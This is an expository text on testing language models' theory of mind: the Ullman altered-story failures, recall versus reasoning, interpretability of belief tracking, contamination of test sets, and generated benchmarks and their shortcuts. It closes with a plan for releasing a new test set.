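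They also expanded Ullman's examples into a larger set. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects, 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two variations, respectively.

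The set has only 73 stories about moved objects, in five categories, so the middle figures are rough. Chance doesn't explain the zeros, since guessing between two containers would give about 50%. But some of GPT-4's wrong answers may have been replies such as "both" or "none of the above", which Shapira and colleagues say were a particular problem with the chattier models. For the stories about labels, their text lists transparent containers among both the categories where newer models improved and those where they got worse, so it's unclear how GPT-4 did on the popcorn type.

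Kosinski revised the tasks later in 2023 and added three true-belief controls to each. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag first, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. A respondent who assumes that characters in such stories are always wrong will fail these controls. The false-belief story and its three controls each had a reversed version, with chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn", which made eight stories with two prompts each. To solve a task, a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly.

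Davinci-003 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected flaws in the stories, and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. The scoring rule accounts for part of these drops, because a respondent who gets each prompt right nine times in ten, independently, would solve only 19% of the tasks. Kosinski compares GPT-4's performance with that of six-year-olds, but studies of children usually score more leniently, so the comparison probably understates how well GPT-4 did.

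Kosinski also replied to Ullman that altering two of the 40 tasks can't show how often a model fails. He added that a model that gets the transparent bag task wrong may misunderstand transparency rather than beliefs, just as a child can fail an intelligence test item because they were never taught the word "regatta".

### From a wrong answer to recall

The argument that a model recalled the answer runs like this:

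1. The model gets the original story right.
2. It gives the old answer to the altered story, where that answer is wrong.
3. A respondent who had worked out the first answer from what the character knows would also get the second one right.
4. Therefore the model did not work out the first answer but recalled it.

The first two steps are observations, and with enough stories they can be quite secure. Most of the dispute is about step 3. Step 4 also does not follow from step 3 alone, because a model can get an answer without reasoning about beliefs or having seen the item.

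The popcorn story falls into that gap. Davinci-003 came out in November 2022, and Kosinski published the stories three months later. Nothing suggests they were public before then, so the model had almost certainly never seen the item Ullman altered. Its failure is therefore at most evidence of template familiarity, not of a leaked item, since the model had probably read many older stories with misleading labels.

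Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, expect models trained on false-belief tasks to make this kind of error. Such a model would attribute a false belief to a character whenever the story has the familiar structure, even if the container is transparent. They call for tests with radically different patterns, since changing the names and objects leaves that structure intact.

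A model can also process the changed detail in a story but miss what it implies. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) modified the transparent-container stories one step at a time to find out where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out such implications. This is good evidence against recall as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence against template familiarity, because every added sentence also makes the story less like the template.

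Some of the alterations are also ambiguous. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it contains either chocolate or popcorn, so a test with only those two options would have no correct answer. In the story with transparent containers, John has just come home, and the text still says that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could take the question to be about the moment before he looks. Ullman tried a version in which John looks carefully around the room, and the model still failed, so this ambiguity can't fully explain its failures.

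Readers also expect a storyteller to mention things for a reason. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may treat every detail as relevant, including a label that no longer matters. They add that people rarely write the obvious, so the training text would contain few stories in which someone looks at a bag of popcorn and correctly believes it is popcorn.

People make these mistakes too. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave Ullman-style alterations to 757 people, who failed on half of them. This doesn't show that those people had memorized the popcorn story or that they lack a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues note that they can't tell whether people and models stuck to a familiar script or didn't think about the physical change.

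Weak reasoning could also explain lower scores on altered stories. The original popcorn story requires one inference, from the label to Sam's belief. The transparent version requires two: that Sam can see the popcorn, and that she should trust what she sees over what she reads. A model that makes each inference only some of the time will do worse on the altered story even if it recalls nothing. This would explain a moderate drop better than GPT-4's scores of zero, which look more like a consistent mistake than unreliable reasoning.

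### Controls

These explanations predict different results when testers change the story further. The table shows what each one would lead you to expect.

| Explanation of the error | Altered version of an unpublished story | Altered story that spells out what the character sees | People given the altered story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a published item | Model gets it right | Mostly still wrong | Mostly right |
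| Template familiarity | Wrong | Often still wrong | Mostly right |
| Missed implication | Wrong | Right | Mostly right |
| Ambiguous alteration | Mixed | Mostly right | Mixed |
| Weak reasoning | Mixed | Better | Mostly right |

An unpublished story is the most useful control for detecting leaked items. It has the same logic as the published story but new people, objects and wording, and the tester writes both an original and an altered version of it. Neither version was in the model's training data, so if the model scores lower on the altered one, recall can't be the cause.

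Suppose a model recalls the key for a share r of the published stories and always repeats it, even when the story has changed. On the rest, its accuracy is A for original versions and B for altered ones. Its scores on the published stories and their altered versions are then

r + (1 − r)A and (1 − r)B

The drop between them is r + (1 − r)(A − B). On new stories, the drop is just A − B. If D is the drop on published stories and d the drop on new ones, then

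r = (D − d) / (1 − d)

For example, a model's accuracy might fall from 85% to 45% when published stories are altered, and from 80% to 60% when new ones are. The first drop alone suggests that the model recalls 40% of the published answers. Allowing for the extra difficulty of altered stories lowers the estimate to (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 25%. This estimate assumes that the published and new stories are equally hard, which testers can check by giving both sets to people. It also leaves out answers that the model recalls but rejects because it notices the change.

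Strachan and colleagues ran part of this comparison by writing new items with the same logic as the published ones for false belief, faux pas, hinting and Strange Stories. The models were near perfect on both sets of false-belief items, and GPT-4's scores on the other tests did not differ significantly between old and new items. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas items, although people found them slightly easier. Recall of the published items would produce such a drop, but GPT-3.5 had scored close to zero on those items, so recall could not have been helping it much. These results don't rule out familiarity with the template, because the new items follow the same patterns.

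Shapira and colleagues suspect that models did well on their true-belief versions partly because the correct contents usually came last in the story, so a model could pass by repeating the last thing mentioned. Changing the order of the sentences would show whether models were doing this.

It also helps to offer more than two options. If "popcorn" and "chocolate" are the only choices, every wrong answer is the correct answer to the original story, so the tester can't distinguish a model that is recalling that story from one that is making some other error. Adding "crisps" and "she can't tell" would separate the two cases.

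Hint stories are harder to alter cleanly than false-belief stories. The salt story could be changed so that Cao Sheng asks his question while writing a shopping list instead of after tasting his dinner. The complaint about the food would then no longer be the best answer. But he could be asking whether the salt has run out or reminding his partner to buy some, so the altered item would have two defensible answers.

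### Later models

The failures of 2023 are less common in models that reason before they answer. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because models may have trained on the published ones. They tested reasoning models including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude, and found them consistently more robust to changes in the stories and prompts. They think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but have not gained a new kind of reasoning about minds.

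That would fit missed implications and weak reasoning, since writing out its reasoning gives a model more chances to take the transparency into account. De Haan and colleagues graded explanations as well as answers, but the comparison between models is imperfect because they graded the reasoning itself for some models and the reply to a follow-up question for others.

A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a false-belief task from 2007 in which the containers also change places. GPT-5 gave the correct container a probability of about 100% at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o sometimes chose the container that now stood where the correct one had been. This mistake concerns the containers rather than the character's belief, because the answer still has the character return to the original place.

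When a story states who saw what, even fairly small models do well. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Three seven-billion-parameter models could say what colour Carol thinks the cup is, whichever painter came last, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors in 60 trials each. Because these stories don't require a model to infer that people can see into a transparent container, the results make it more plausible that reasoning about such containers, rather than about beliefs, caused much of the difficulty models had in 2023.

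Strong reasoning models, at least up to GPT-5, therefore seem to have largely stopped making the plain errors that Ullman found. However, a pass means less than it did in 2023, because the transparent-bag story has been public for more than three years and many papers explain the right answer, so a model can now have learned the altered story's template too. Ullman anticipated this and apologized in a footnote to future researchers for "shooting" them "in the foot".

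### What happens inside a model

Researchers can also examine how a model arrives at its answer. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 1,920 attention heads. Each head is a small component that brings information from earlier words to the word the model is processing.

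In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Bob drives it to Juniper Lane while she watches, so she will look for it on Juniper Lane. In a matching story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Bob moves it to Elm Avenue after Alice leaves. She will again look on Juniper Lane, but this time her belief is out of date. The researchers replaced one head's output in the first story with the same head's output from the second. If the head only carries the answer, the swap should make no difference, because both stories have the same answer. If it encodes that Alice's belief is out of date, the swap should push the model towards Elm Avenue, the truck's old location in the first story.

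They measured the push with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each head,

effect = (logit of Elm Avenue − logit of Juniper Lane, after the swap) − (the same difference before the swap)

The heads that tracked this divergence between belief and world were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. A largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When both the divergence and the answer changed, the effects across all heads closely matched the sum of the two separate patterns (correlation 0.98). Gemma-2-27B-it, a model from another developer, showed a similar division.

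Sahin and colleagues then repeated the experiment without any beliefs. In one version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the picture. In the other, a short Python program either copies a list or gives the same list a second name. If the original list changes later, the copy keeps the old values, while the second name shows the new ones. Across heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code.

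The signals were also partly interchangeable. The researchers calculated how the activity of 22 divergence heads changes when a belief goes out of date, then added that change to the heads' activity on other belief stories. This shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 20.9 logits more than a random change of the same size did. The change calculated from photographs shifted it by 23.2 logits, and the one from code by 15.6. Transfer was weaker on code prompts, where the changes from beliefs and photographs had less than 40% of the effect of the change from code.

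Simple recall of false-belief stories would not explain these results, because repeating a memorized answer about Sally's basket would not require heads that also track Python lists. But the stories were new, so the model could not have recalled them as items. The study therefore shows that Qwen has another way to solve such problems, not that it uses it on a famous story whose answer it has memorized. A very abstract template also remains possible, as the researchers acknowledge, since in all three kinds of prompt something is stored, the world changes, and the question is about what was stored.

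The evidence favours a general computation over one specific to beliefs, at least for simple stories. Sahin and colleagues did not find attention heads that worked only for beliefs, though such heads might exist elsewhere in the model or matter in harder tasks. Steele and colleagues reached a compatible result in other models, where the same internal "slot" holds both the colour Anna believes the cup to be and its real colour, and a separate signal selects which one to report. They say a companion study found the same arrangement for fictional and counterfactual statements, which suggests that it isn't used only for beliefs.

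A general divergence detector could also help explain why models fail the transparent-bag version. The label still doesn't match the contents when Sam can see the popcorn. A model that detects this mismatch but doesn't check whether it misleads Sam would answer "chocolate" without recalling anything. Sahin and colleagues did not test such altered stories. In a model that gets the transparent version wrong, swapping the divergence heads' outputs between the opaque and transparent versions would show whether those heads respond to both in the same way.

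## Fresh, generated and hidden test items

A model can't recall the answer to a test item that wasn't in its training data, so some test writers write new stories, some generate them with a program, and others keep the items hidden. New stories lose this protection once somebody publishes them, generated stories can all share the same weakness, and readers have to trust whoever runs a hidden test.

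### ToMBench after its release

ToMBench's stories were new in 2024, but Chen and colleagues said in their paper that they would put the code and data on GitHub. According to srclog's *ToMBench* page, the repository is public under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and republish the material.

The answer keys are almost certainly public too. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) scored nine models on ToMBench's own questions about 895 of its stories, which required the keys. Several unrelated groups have also published ToMBench scores, which makes it less likely that the keys were only shared privately.

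OmniToM uses the old stories for a new task, in which models list the facts of each story and what every character believes. The task is meant to catch errors that a correct answer can hide. In one example, Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly states that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, which contain 22,343 entries, after the researchers had compared its work with human annotations of 21 other stories.

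A model that has memorized only the ToMBench answers can't pass this new task by repeating them. However, OmniToM is also public, and its list for a false-belief story would normally include where the absent character thinks the object is, which is the answer to the ToMBench question. OmniToM, like CogToM, can therefore leak ToMBench answers.

### What each protection covers

The table compares six ways to protect a test. They work against different leaks, so testers can combine them.

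| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Whom others have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stories | Recall of older items | Leaks after release, familiar patterns | The writers |
| Hidden test set | Training on published copies | Leaks to companies whose models take the test | The organizers |
| Marker string | Accidental training on marked files | Copies without the marker | Developers |
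| Encrypted files | Automatic collection from the web | Copies that somebody has unpacked | Everyone with the password |
| Scheduled replacement | Leaks that build up over years | Leaks before the next replacement | The team that matches the difficulty |
| Blocked web access | Finding answers during the test | Recall from training | Whoever runs the test |

To test a company's commercial model, organizers of a hidden test have to send the stories to the company's servers, where the company could store them and use them for training. The organizers can keep the answer keys to themselves, but the company could still have people or another model answer the stored questions. OpenToM is a public test, but its creators have the same concern. According to a copy of its description on AlphaNeural, they ask people not to try its questions where the data might end up in training, though nobody can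 enforce that request.

Outsiders can't check the answer keys of a hidden test either. If the amusement park item were in a hidden set, no outsider could point out that a quieter visit is as good an answer as the noise-control research. Organizers can ease this problem by showing the items to an independent reviewer.

Reporting scores on a hidden test also leaks a little information about it. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a 100-item test, each with a long-run accuracy of 70%. If the versions made independent errors, the best score would average about 79% by luck alone. Versions of one model share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller, but the risk is still a good reason to limit how often each developer can submit.

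A marker string, or canary, is a long random code that test writers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it, but they have to choose to do this, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they did. The search will also miss some copies, because a paper that quotes the salt story probably won't include the code. Testers can also give a model the first half of the code and ask for the rest. If the model completes it correctly, it must have trained on text that contained the code, because nobody could guess the rest. If it fails, that is very weak evidence that it didn't train on such text.

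Encrypting test files stops web crawlers from reading them. Test writers often publish the password beside the download so that people can still open the files, but a single person can undo the protection by uploading a decrypted copy.

Replacing the items on a schedule limits how long a leak can affect scores. But if scores rise from 70% to 75% after a replacement, the models may have improved or the new items may be easier. Someone also has to write and check new items for as long as the test is in use.

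Wang and colleagues, who studied leaks during web searches, recommend that testers publish the search logs and run search agents in sandboxes, closed environments from which the agents can't reach copies of the test. Blocking a few well-known data sites is not enough, since in one example from the study the agent took its answer from Chegg, a homework site.

Blocking the whole web can remove useful information along with the leaked answers. Without search, Tongyi Deep Research's accuracy on the medical entrance exam fell from 87.3% to 72.5%. If the questions whose answers it found online were of average difficulty, the leaked answers account for only about five of the 15 points lost. Blocking search should reduce accuracy less on theory-of-mind items, because the story usually contains all the information needed to answer.

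### Filling in a causal template

Items generated by a program are much easier to replace. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built BigToM, a bank of 5,000 items, in three stages (*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, 2023).

1. **Draw up a causal template.** What people perceive affects what they believe, and their beliefs and desires lead to actions. The researchers turned this into a list of slots, such as a person's desire, first action and belief, an event that changes the situation, and whether the person notices the event.
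2. **Have a language model fill the slots.** GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each. In one scenario, Noor is a barista who wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk.
3. **Combine the sentences into items.** If the story says that Noor sees the swap, she believes the pitcher contains almond milk. If it says that she doesn't see it, she still believes it contains oat milk.

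The same sentences can also test whether a respondent can infer a belief from an action. The story can leave out whether Noor saw the swap and say that she reaches for the oat milk in the fridge again. The respondent then has to infer that she knows about the almond milk. A control version replaces the coworker's swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. Each of the 200 filled templates yields 25 versions.

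This design can detect some shortcuts. For example, a model that always assumes a false belief will fail when Noor sees the swap. GPT-4 got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right 97% of the time when it had to infer beliefs from what the character saw, but only 40% of the time when it had to infer them from actions. People also found it hard to infer beliefs from actions, scoring 82% on the true-belief versions and 72% on the false-belief ones. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to real uncertainty about what the character had noticed, so some of the answers marked correct are open to dispute.

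The 5,000 items are less varied than a reader might expect from such a large set, and one leaked scenario can reveal the background to 25 of them. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences follow similar patterns, and they estimate that about 3% of the items contain commonsense errors. They also found that a model can solve most of the items by copying the reasoning in a single worked example. Changing the names and settings doesn't protect against a model's familiarity with the template.

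GPT-4 wrote the items it was tested on, which might have given it an advantage. To check this, the researchers had Claude 2 write another set. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own and did better than Claude 2, so writing the items doesn't seem to have helped it much.

### Searching for difficult stories

ExploreToM, the generator described by Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, gives a language model less control over the answers.

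1. **Choose a setting.** A language model proposes characters, rooms, objects and containers that plausibly belong together.
2. **Track what everyone knows.** A program has a list of possible actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. It also has rules for how each action changes people's beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Diane watches in secret, the program records that both know about the salt and that Beth doesn't know Diane saw her.
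3. **Write the questions and keys.** The program takes both directly from its records, so no language model has to judge what the characters believe.
4. **Search for a hard sequence of actions.** The program builds stories a few actions at a time, tests a chosen model on them and continues with those on which it does badly.
5. **Turn the actions into prose.** A language model rewrites them one by one as a more natural story. The researchers use these versions only for training and test models on the plain lists of actions.

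The search, a standard method called A*, gives each partial story s a cost

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the chosen model's accuracy on questions about the story so far. The second term depends on how easily the story can still meet the tester's requirements, such as having four characters. The program tries 50 random continuations and calculates

h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − share of continuations that meet the requirements)

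It prefers stories with a low total cost. Since h(s) can't exceed 0.1, the model's accuracy usually matters most.

A human checker agreed with 99% of the answer keys for the plain lists but only 89% for the prose versions, so making the stories sound natural introduced some ambiguity or error. In at least 78% of the stories that Sclar and colleagues generated from random sequences of actions, all the characters had the same relevant beliefs, so no question required telling one character's view from another's.

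Choosing stories that are hard for one model can also distort comparisons with other models. The table shows accuracy on sets of 1,000 questions about stories chosen to be hard for three models.

| Stories chosen to be hard for | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57% | 68% | 11 points |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 1 point |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68% | 74% | 6 points |

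The stories chosen to be hard for Mixtral give the fairest comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, because neither was the target. Sclar and colleagues also report scores as low as 0% for Llama and 9% for GPT-4o, but those come from the hardest kinds of story and from searches that targeted the model being tested. They show that the search can find a model's weaknesses, but they don't measure how often the model fails on ordinary stories.

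### New stories with an old shortcut

A generator can produce thousands of new stories whose answers are still predictable. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generates stories in which five people enter a room, take turns moving an object or leaving it in place, and then exit one by one. In some stories, people later make false claims about the object's location. The questions range from zeroth order (where the object really is) to fourth order (where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is).

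To make the answers hard to guess, He and colleagues added irrelevant sentences and checked that the correct locations were spread fairly evenly across the stories. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) still uses Hi-ToM, where random guessing among the 15 options would be right 6.7% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues nevertheless found a simple rule that they say reaches 95% on Hi-ToM, and 99% on its third- and fourth-order questions. The rule is to answer with the object's location when the outermost person in the question left. Suppose Charlotte leaves while a pear is in a suitcase. Aiden then moves it to a crate and leaves, and Isabella moves it to a chest. The question is where Charlotte thinks Isabella thinks Aiden thinks the pear is. Charlotte is the outermost person and missed both moves, so a respondent can answer "the suitcase" without considering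 Isabella or Aiden.

The rule doesn't always work. If the question is where Isabella thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is, the rule gives the chest, but the right answer is still the suitcase, because Isabella saw Charlotte leave before the moves.

The 99% is also hard to reconcile with the released answer keys. *Beyond Belief Nesting*, the study behind HopToM, found that Hi-ToM contains every question twice, in two prompt formats, and that the two copies have different keys for 138 of its 600 questions, including 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. A rule that gives both copies the same answer can match only one key when the keys differ, so it couldn't score above 77% on all the fourth-order copies. Zhong and colleagues may have used only one format or generated more stories with the same program.

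The same audit supports their broader point, because in 85% of fourth-order questions the correct answer was also either the answer to a question with fewer layers of belief or the object's actual final location.

Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in ExploreToM too. They report that 58% of its questions ask for a room, and that naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the other 42%, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together the two rules score 87%. These figures probably cover only some of ExploreToM's questions, because the released sample also includes yes/no questions.

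### What models learn from flawed items

Training on items with shortcuts can raise a score without improving the ability the test should measure. Zhong and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM. It gained up to 47 points on that test but lost at least six on Hi-ToM. A seven-billion-parameter model rose from 62.0% to 95.8% on ExploreToM and fell from 43.6% to 34.2% on Hi-ToM.

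The flawed items also obscured which training method worked best. On ExploreToM, the larger model scored between 94% and 96% with all three methods, and the method that had it reason before answering came last. On OpenToM, which passed the audit, that method scored 89%, compared with 83% and 79% for the other two.

Sclar and colleagues had found the opposite effect on Hi-ToM. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on nearly 80,000 ExploreToM examples, its score rose from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 68% to 95% on ToMi, the bank of short false-belief stories.

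The choice of training examples may explain much of the disagreement. Sclar and colleagues balanced the number of questions across story types and found that training on a larger share of stories that require theory of mind improved results on ToMi. If many of the questions Zhong and colleagues selected could be answered by naming the only room in the story, training on them would have done little to teach the model to track beliefs. The two groups also used different base models. Hi-ToM has shortcuts too, so neither the rise nor the fall in scores on it is good evidence about theory of mind.

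### Counting the events behind a belief

HopToM proposes a way to check how many layers of belief a question really tests. Its example, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", has four layers, so most test writers would call it fourth-order.

Suppose all four people watch someone put the cake in a box, and each knows that the others are watching. Amy thinks the cake is in the box, she thinks Ben thinks so, and so on. This one event determines the answer at all four layers of belief, so a respondent who remembers only the cake's last move will answer correctly.

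Now suppose people leave one at a time, and everyone still there sees each person go. All four see the cake go into the box, and Dan leaves. Carol, Ben and Amy then see it moved to the fridge, and Carol leaves. Ben and Amy see it moved to a cupboard, and Ben leaves. Finally, Amy puts it on a shelf.

| Layer | Latest event that settles it | Location |
|---|---|---|
| What Amy thinks | Amy moves the cake alone | Shelf |
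| What Amy thinks Ben thinks | The move that Amy and Ben see | Cupboard |
| What Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | The move that Amy, Ben and Carol see | Fridge |
| What Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks | The placing that all four see | Box |

The effective order is the number of different events in the middle column. If s₁ is the event that settles the first layer, s₂ the event that settles the second, and so on up to s_k, then

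r = the number of distinct events among s₁, s₂, …, s_k

The question has an effective order of one in the first story and four in the second. It has full effective order when r equals k, the number of layers.

Even a question with full effective order can have a shortcut. In the second story, the correct answer is the box, which is also where Dan thinks the cake is and the first place mentioned. A test writer could add an ending in which Dan looks through the window unnoticed and sees the cake on the shelf. The answer would still be the box, but Dan would no longer believe the cake was there. The writer would also have to vary the order of events so that the first location isn't always correct.

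By this count, only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) need four different events, and the average is 2.07. Just over half of the layers that add no new event are there because an extra person witnessed the same event as the others. Another third are there because someone left but the object did not move before the next relevant event. In the rest, a single statement in the story established several beliefs at once. Among the second-order questions in the audit, 36.2% of those in ToMi and 6.6% of the location questions in ExploreToM need two different events.

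The researchers also re-examined a test from *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which reported that GPT-4 matched people on tasks of up to the sixth order. That test counts the respondent and mental states that are not nested as layers, so its fifth- and sixth-order statements contain only three or four nested mental states. None had an effective order above three. A language model did the counting for these handwritten stories, so the result is less certain than for stories whose events a program recorded.

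A question with a low effective order can still be useful. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question, so its effective order is always one, but it still distinguishes her belief from reality. The measure is mainly useful for checking claims about deeply nested beliefs.

### Scores on certified questions

To build HopToM, the researchers planned who sees what before writing the stories. Each story has five certified questions, one at each order from one to five, all with full effective order. It also has four control questions, most of which need fewer events than their wording suggests.

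The table shows the percentage of certified questions that models answered correctly without options or extended thinking. The last row shows the results of 20 people who answered questions about three of the stories from memory.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
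| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The models' average falls from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth order. Each column has 200 questions, but they are variants of only ten, so small differences between columns mean little. Two models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. The researchers suggest this is because the deepest belief in a certified question usually depends on one of the earliest events, so naming an early location may sometimes give the right answer. HopToM therefore also has a pattern that a developer could train a model to use.

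Most of the drop seems to come from the nesting itself, because the models also did badly on many controls. Averaged over the second to fifth orders, the models scored 4 to 11 points higher on the controls than on the certified questions. This comparison is approximate because the control scores cover only the narrative stories, while the certified scores also cover dialogues.

People showed a much larger difference at fourth order, scoring 41.7% on the controls and 6.7% on the certified questions. But each figure comes from only 60 answers about three stories. People also had to remember who had seen what, so their low scores partly reflect memory. The researchers checked the answer keys against their own record of events, but a group of people who could reread the stories and take their time would be a better check.

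Extended thinking greatly raised the models' average, to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The researchers' own method, HOPTRACE, has the model record who saw or heard what, then uses an ordinary program to work out the nested beliefs. Its scores with extended thinking, 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth, therefore measure the model and the program together.

### A release plan for 240 items

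Suppose a team has written 240 four-option items about hints, beliefs and feelings, each with its own story. It could release them as follows.

1. **Check the items before anyone else sees them.** Two people who don't know the keys answer every item, and the team repairs or drops those on which they disagree. It then tries simple rules, such as choosing the last place mentioned, and runs a choices-only test with an open model on its own computers. For questions about nested beliefs, it counts the events that settle each layer.
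2. **Split the items at random.** The team sets aside 40 as public examples, 100 for the first hidden test and 100 as a reserve.
3. **Publish the examples.** They come with keys and explanations, in an encrypted file with a marker string. The team assumes that they will leak and never uses them for scores.
4. **Make the hidden items checkable later.** An independent reviewer examines the keys of both hidden sets. The team also publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When it eventually releases the items, outsiders can confirm that they are the original ones.
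5. **Measure the difficulty of both hidden sets.** The team runs several open models on both sets on its own computers, so the reserve doesn't go to any company.
6. **Test commercial models on the first set only.** The team keeps the keys, blocks web access and rotates the options. It asks each company to agree not to store the stories or train on them, although it can't verify that the company complies.
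7. **Switch sets after a year.** The team publishes the first set with its keys and the models' answers, then uses the reserve for new scores. It also keeps testing new models on the first set.

The team can roughly check for leaks by testing new models on both sets. Suppose the open models from the first year averaged 76% on the first set and 74% on the reserve, so the first set is about two points easier. A later model scores 90% on the first set, which is now public, and 80% on the reserve. That gap of ten points is eight more than the difference in difficulty would explain.

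With 100 items in each set, the standard error of that ten-point gap is about five points, before allowing for uncertainty about the difficulty. The eight extra points are therefore only weak evidence of a leak. The team would need 400 items in each set to halve that standard error.
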